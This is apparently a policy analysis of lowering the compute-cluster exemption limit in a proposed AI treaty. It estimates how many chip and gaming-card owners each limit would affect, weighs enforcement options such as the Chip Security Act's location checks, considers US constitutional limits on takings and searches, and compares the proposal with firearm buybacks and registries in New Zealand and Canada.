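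### Who each step would affect

Nobody publishes a count of small clusters, so any estimate has to start with a guess. If 1 per cent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents are in clusters of 8 to 16, with 12 in a typical one, lowering the limit to 8 would affect about 12,500 owners, mostly university groups, hospitals and young companies. A standard server with eight H100s would be exactly at the new limit and stay exempt, but one with eight H200s would exceed the memory limit. Nineteen RTX 5090s, about $38,000 at launch prices, would also lose the exemption.

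A limit of 1 would cover some individuals. Three RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of 15,855, just above the 15,824 of a single H100. The memory limit would fall to 80 GB, which would cover the liberal arts college whose AI hardware is one desktop with four RTX 3090s, and anyone with a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB. If shared memory counts, some laptops would exceed the limit too, because Apple sells a MacBook Pro with 128 GB.

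This step would affect about 90,000 more owners, assuming that another 1 per cent of the world's AI chips are in clusters averaging three H100-equivalents and that one in fifty of the roughly 2 million owners of a top gaming card has at least three of them. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower.

The evidence about single gaming cards is better. A limit of 0.3 H100-equivalents would cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but none of Nvidia's cheaper gaming cards. Valve, which runs the Steam games store, surveys its users' hardware every month. The RTX 4090 has appeared in about 1 per cent of the computers surveyed, and the RTX 5090 had reached a few tenths of a per cent by late 2025. Applied to the 132 million monthly users Valve reported for 2021, those shares would mean about 1.3 million RTX 4090s and several hundred thousand RTX 5090s.

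The market analysts Jon Peddie Research counted about 65 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2023 and 2024. The estimate of 1.3 million would be 2 per cent of that total, a plausible share for a card with a launch price of $1,599. The Steam survey is voluntary and misses cards in computers that nobody uses for games, and Steam has grown since 2021, so two million owners is a reasonable round figure for this step.

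At this level, the authorities would have to apply the memory limit to each card separately. Scaled down to 0.3 of an H100, the limit for a whole building would be only 24 GB, and two ordinary 16 GB gaming PCs in one home would exceed it.

The table compares these costs with the benefit of each step. The last column is based on the earlier calculation that 234 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and on the generous assumption that slow links between sites would not delay the work.

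| Limit in H100-equivalents | Owners newly affected | Exempt sites needed for a banned run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 15 |
| 8 | About 12,500 | 30 |
| 1 | About 90,000 | 234 |
| 0.3 (one top gaming card) | About 2 million | About 1,000, with one RTX 5080 each |

Evaders need the least hardware for further training of an existing model, where the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. They would need only two sites under a limit of 16, three under a limit of 8, 24 under a limit of 1 and about 100 under the lowest limit. Halving the limit from 16 to 8 therefore adds only one accomplice. A limit of 1 makes a much bigger difference, since 24 people are hard to keep quiet. The lowest limit would require even more accomplices, but it would regulate about 2 million people.

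### Finding small sites

Scher and colleagues say sites get harder to find as they get smaller, from easy at 100,000 chips to possibly quite difficult below 100. They expect even a limit of 16 chips to be challenging to enforce.

A utility might notice an eight-chip H100 server that ran day and night for months, since it can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The utility could not pick out a gaming card like the RTX 5090, which draws 575 watts, less than a small electric heater.

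Scher and colleagues also suggest interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Those interviews would help little below a limit of 8, because a person can install a graphics card in a few minutes with a screwdriver.

MIRI researchers decided against registering every powerful chip partly because they thought whistleblowers would help expose new clusters. That is reasonable for a laboratory with a dozen employees, but someone training a model alone at home has no colleagues to report it. The researchers also call monitoring consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable", whether or not it would work.

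Enforcement would have to become more intrusive each time the limit was lowered. For a limit of 8, sales records and compulsory registration might be enough, since a few manufacturers sell most servers and the buyers are organisations with accounts and purchasing departments. Inspectors would visit offices and machine rooms.

At a limit of one H100-equivalent, officials would also need records of what individuals buy. Under the draft, governments would already track sales above that size, so some of these records would exist. Second-hand sales would be harder to track. A buyer could collect three RTX 4090s from three strangers online, and nobody would have a record unless private sellers had to report each sale.

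A limit at one gaming card would require shops to check identification and record serial numbers, and owners to report every resale, loss and breakage. The authorities might also want software on the device, perhaps in the driver that a card needs to work, to identify the card and report signs of training. Owners could refuse updates or disconnect the computer from the internet, and officials would then have to either send someone to the house or let them ignore the rule.

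Staffing home inspections would be manageable. An inspector who saw four homes a day for 220 days a year could visit 880, so checking 2 million homes annually would take about 2,300 inspectors. But those visits would cover only people who had admitted to owning a card. To find other owners, inspectors would have to search homes without knowing whether there was a card inside.

### Tracking chips under the Chip Security Act

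Location verification, which checks remotely where a chip is, might reduce the need for visits. The United States is close to requiring it for some exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips to China.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a signed statement from a reliable American company that it still controls the chips, or an electronic location check.

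The amendment would exempt gaming cards because it excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", the same test that American export controls use. It also could not impose requirements on any chip inside the United States, so American gamers and universities would see no change. A German university with H100s might have to account for them.

Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally defined covered products by their export classification, which would seem to include the RTX 5090. Legislators narrowed the bill to spare gaming cards before it had taken effect, which is some evidence that a rule affecting gamers would be politically awkward.

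In the electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from less than 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up to make the chip look closer. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

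The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, puts the location accuracy at about 50 miles. That would show whether a chip had left Malaysia for China without revealing anyone's street address or what the chip was computing. The group says companies would hold the data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Such a record would reveal little more than a business address for a data centre, but for gaming cards it would list people and where they live.

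Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that built-in controls would give hackers a way into the chips and damage customers' trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly warns that location checks could weaken the systems that depend on the chips.

Supporters reply that the bill rules out most of this. The June text says nothing in it directs officials to require a kill switch, physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that operators already collect detailed readings of each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about their work than a rough location can. But any added software can contain mistakes, so the security objection remains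 even though the bill forbids deliberate weaknesses.

The objection that tracking is impossible has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that of course they could track the chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some cloud-computing customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

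The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which expected it to cost the government about $12 million by 2031. In July it was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final package, and that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too.

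Even if Congress later extended the Act to gaming cards, the location check would do little to enforce a limit on cluster size. With an accuracy of 50 miles, it could not distinguish 38 RTX 5090s in a warehouse from 38 in gamers' homes across a city. A more precise check could, but only by learning which house each card was in. Location verification would help a treaty mainly by showing when chips had moved to a country that had not signed it.

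### Paying owners

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use this power to gather chips.

It is less clear whether the government would have to pay owners who kept title to their chips and used them remotely. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a rule that made raisin growers hand part of their crop to the government. It held that the government must pay compensation when it takes physical possession of movable goods, just as when it takes land, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. A laboratory would have a similar argument if the government moved its servers into someone else's building.

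A government might avoid paying owners by banning possession above the limit and letting them decide what to do with the excess. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California upheld a ban on large ammunition magazines and found no taking, partly because owners could sell the magazines, alter them or move them out of the state. An owner of 12 H100s could likewise sell four. The option to sell would be worth less under a treaty, because nearly every buyer would face the same limit.

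Courts also denied compensation to owners of bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, when the federal government ordered them to destroy the devices or hand them in. The appeals court reasoned that federal law already banned machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks, and that the government could read that ban as including bump stocks. That reasoning would be hard to apply to graphics cards, which have always been legal.

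Buying the hardware would be affordable, so its price is a poor reason to keep the limit at 16. Worldwide, the chips in 12,500 clusters of 12 would cost $4.7 billion at $31,000 per H100, and two million gaming cards would cost $3.4 billion at an average of $1,700. Used hardware would usually be cheaper, though a treaty that made chips scarce could raise the price. All the world's AI hardware would cost around $465 billion at the H100's price, so buying the small clusters or the gaming cards would add about 1 per cent.

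### Entering homes

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and courts apply it most strictly to homes. To search a house, police normally need a warrant from a judge, based on good evidence that they will find something illegal there, and the fact that a resident plays computer games would not be enough.

Routine inspections have a lower standard than searches for evidence. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant if a resident refuses to let them in, but that a judge may approve inspections of a whole area without evidence about each house. A chip inspectorate might cite this precedent, but a court might well treat its inspections as ordinary searches for evidence. The danger to neighbours is less direct than with fire or disease, and an inspector looking for a banned training run would want to examine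 the resident's files as well as the wiring.

Businesses have less protection from warrantless searches than homes do. Officials can inspect a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms dealing and mining, without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to add hotels to the group and said it had recognised only four such industries. Data centres could become a fifth, or their operators could accept inspections as a condition of a licence, but neither route would let officials search a home without a warrant.

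Searching from outside also has legal limits. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from cannabis grow lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and presumptively needed a warrant. The same rule would apply to agents looking for heat from a rack of graphics cards. In 2018 an appeals court held that a city's collection of household electricity readings every 15 minutes was also a search, but a reasonable one, because the city used the data to run its grid rather than to prosecute people. Using the readings to find hidden chips would undermine that reasoning.

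Sales records are easier to obtain, since American courts have generally let the government get business records without a warrant. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for the location history of mobile phones, which reveals where people go. The location of a desktop computer reveals much less, so a registry based on purchases would probably survive a challenge that would defeat a search of homes.

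A treaty limit of 8 would therefore fit fairly well within American law, because most owners above that limit are organisations. At a limit of one gaming card, the government could make people register but would struggle to check whether they had. Legal protections against searches vary by country, and some countries have few. This would complicate verification, because China could search homes for hidden cards in ways that the United States could not.

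### What happened when governments asked for guns

No government has asked households to hand over or register computer chips. Several have done this with firearms, and official auditors in New Zealand and Canada examined the results.

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month, and the police ran a buyback until 20 December. They paid 95 per cent of a set price for nearly new weapons, 70 per cent for used ones and 25 per cent for those in poor condition.

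New Zealand's Auditor-General reported in 2020 that the police had collected or arranged the modification of 61,332 newly banned firearms. Compensation came to about NZ$120 million. The Auditor-General expected administration to cost up to NZ$35 million, almost twice the NZ$18 million set aside for it. At that upper estimate, the total is around NZ$2,500 per firearm, including NZ$570 for administration.

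The audit found the scheme well managed but could not determine how well it had worked, because nobody knew how many of the banned firearms existed. Owners had needed a personal licence but did not have to register most guns individually. Estimates ran from under 60,000 to well over 150,000, so the police might have collected nearly all of them or fewer than half. In December 2019, a software supplier's error also let a gun dealer see other owners' personal details, including addresses and bank account numbers.

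A 1995 Canadian law created a national gun registry that included ordinary rifles and shotguns. Owners could keep their guns but had to register them by the beginning of 2003. The Justice Department had told Parliament that fees would cover almost all of the cost, leaving taxpayers to pay about C$2 million. In 2002 the Auditor General found that the programme would cost more than C$1 billion by 2004–05, and in 2006 she put its net cost to March 2005 at C$946 million.

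By then the programme had registered about 7 million of the nearly 8 million firearms that a government survey had estimated, though critics believed the true total was much higher. The cost works out at about C$135 per gun, including licensing the owners. The auditors also found incomplete and outdated records. Several provinces opposed the registry, and many rural owners resented it. In 2012 Parliament abolished registration of long guns and ordered the records destroyed.

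Both programmes suggest that many households will comply, even if it leaves them somewhat worse off, and that administration will cost more than governments expect. If officials missed a third of the 2 million top gaming cards, they would miss about 230,000 H100-equivalents, close to the total that Plan A expects governments to miss.

The analogy with guns is imperfect, and some of the differences would make chips easier to register and collect. People keep guns for generations, but most of the powerful graphics cards now in use are only a few years old, and many came from large shops with electronic records. Cards also lose value quickly as faster ones appear, so owners have less reason to keep old ones. A single missing gun can be used to kill someone, but a missing card is harmless unless somebody combines it with many others, so a chip registry could have more gaps and still work.

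Chips would be harder to collect than guns in other ways. New Zealand acted after a massacre, so everyone understood the reason, and its police could write to about 250,000 licensed owners. There is no list of gamers, and an owner who knows that one card cannot train a dangerous model may see no reason to cooperate. People also use their graphics cards every day, for work as well as games. As with guns, the owners who complied would probably be the ones who posed the least risk, in this case those least likely to join a secret project.

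### The case for a lower limit

The argument for a lower limit is that a government could reverse the mistake of setting it too low by giving researchers and hobbyists their hardware back. If the limit were too high and a single missed project built a superintelligence, the government could not undo the catastrophe that MIRI expects. Someone who gave that outcome even a small probability could accept a great deal of inconvenience to reduce the risk.

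Timing strengthens the argument, because politicians find it easier to restrict something before most voters own it. Only about 2 million people now have a graphics card above 0.3 H100-equivalents. But manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop cards in 2024, and each generation is faster than the last. In several years an ordinary gaming PC may exceed that level, and a limit that would now affect a small group of enthusiasts would then affect most people who play computer games.

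Improvements in training methods are another reason to leave a margin. At the threefold yearly gain MIRI cites, 16 H100s could do two and a half years from now what takes 256 today. A government that began with a limit of one H100 would have the same two and a half years before exempt clusters became as capable as those the draft now allows, or about a year and a half at the sixfold rate.

A smaller reduction, such as from 16 to 8, would gain less than eight months at the threefold rate and less than five at the sixfold rate, about as long as the authorities would need to find the newly covered clusters. A lower limit cannot replace restrictions on research, though it would give the authorities more time to notice if those restrictions were failing.

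A lower limit also reduces the danger only as far as people obey it or officials can enforce it. It would work best against a private group that has a few dozen chips and worries about breaking the law. It would do almost nothing to stop a government that hides 100,000 chips, because that government would already be violating the limit of 16. The catastrophe that home searches are meant to prevent could still come from a state project, and inspectors looking for gaming cards would not be available to look for that project.

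Recording new sales would keep some of the advantage of acting early. If distributors began keeping serial numbers and buyers' names for cards above 0.3 H100-equivalents, most such cards in use would be on record within about five years, without home searches. A government could then lower the surrender limit if the evidence required it. But owners would have good reason to suspect that the list was meant for later surrender, as many Canadian gun owners suspected of their registry, and some would buy their next card second-hand for cash.
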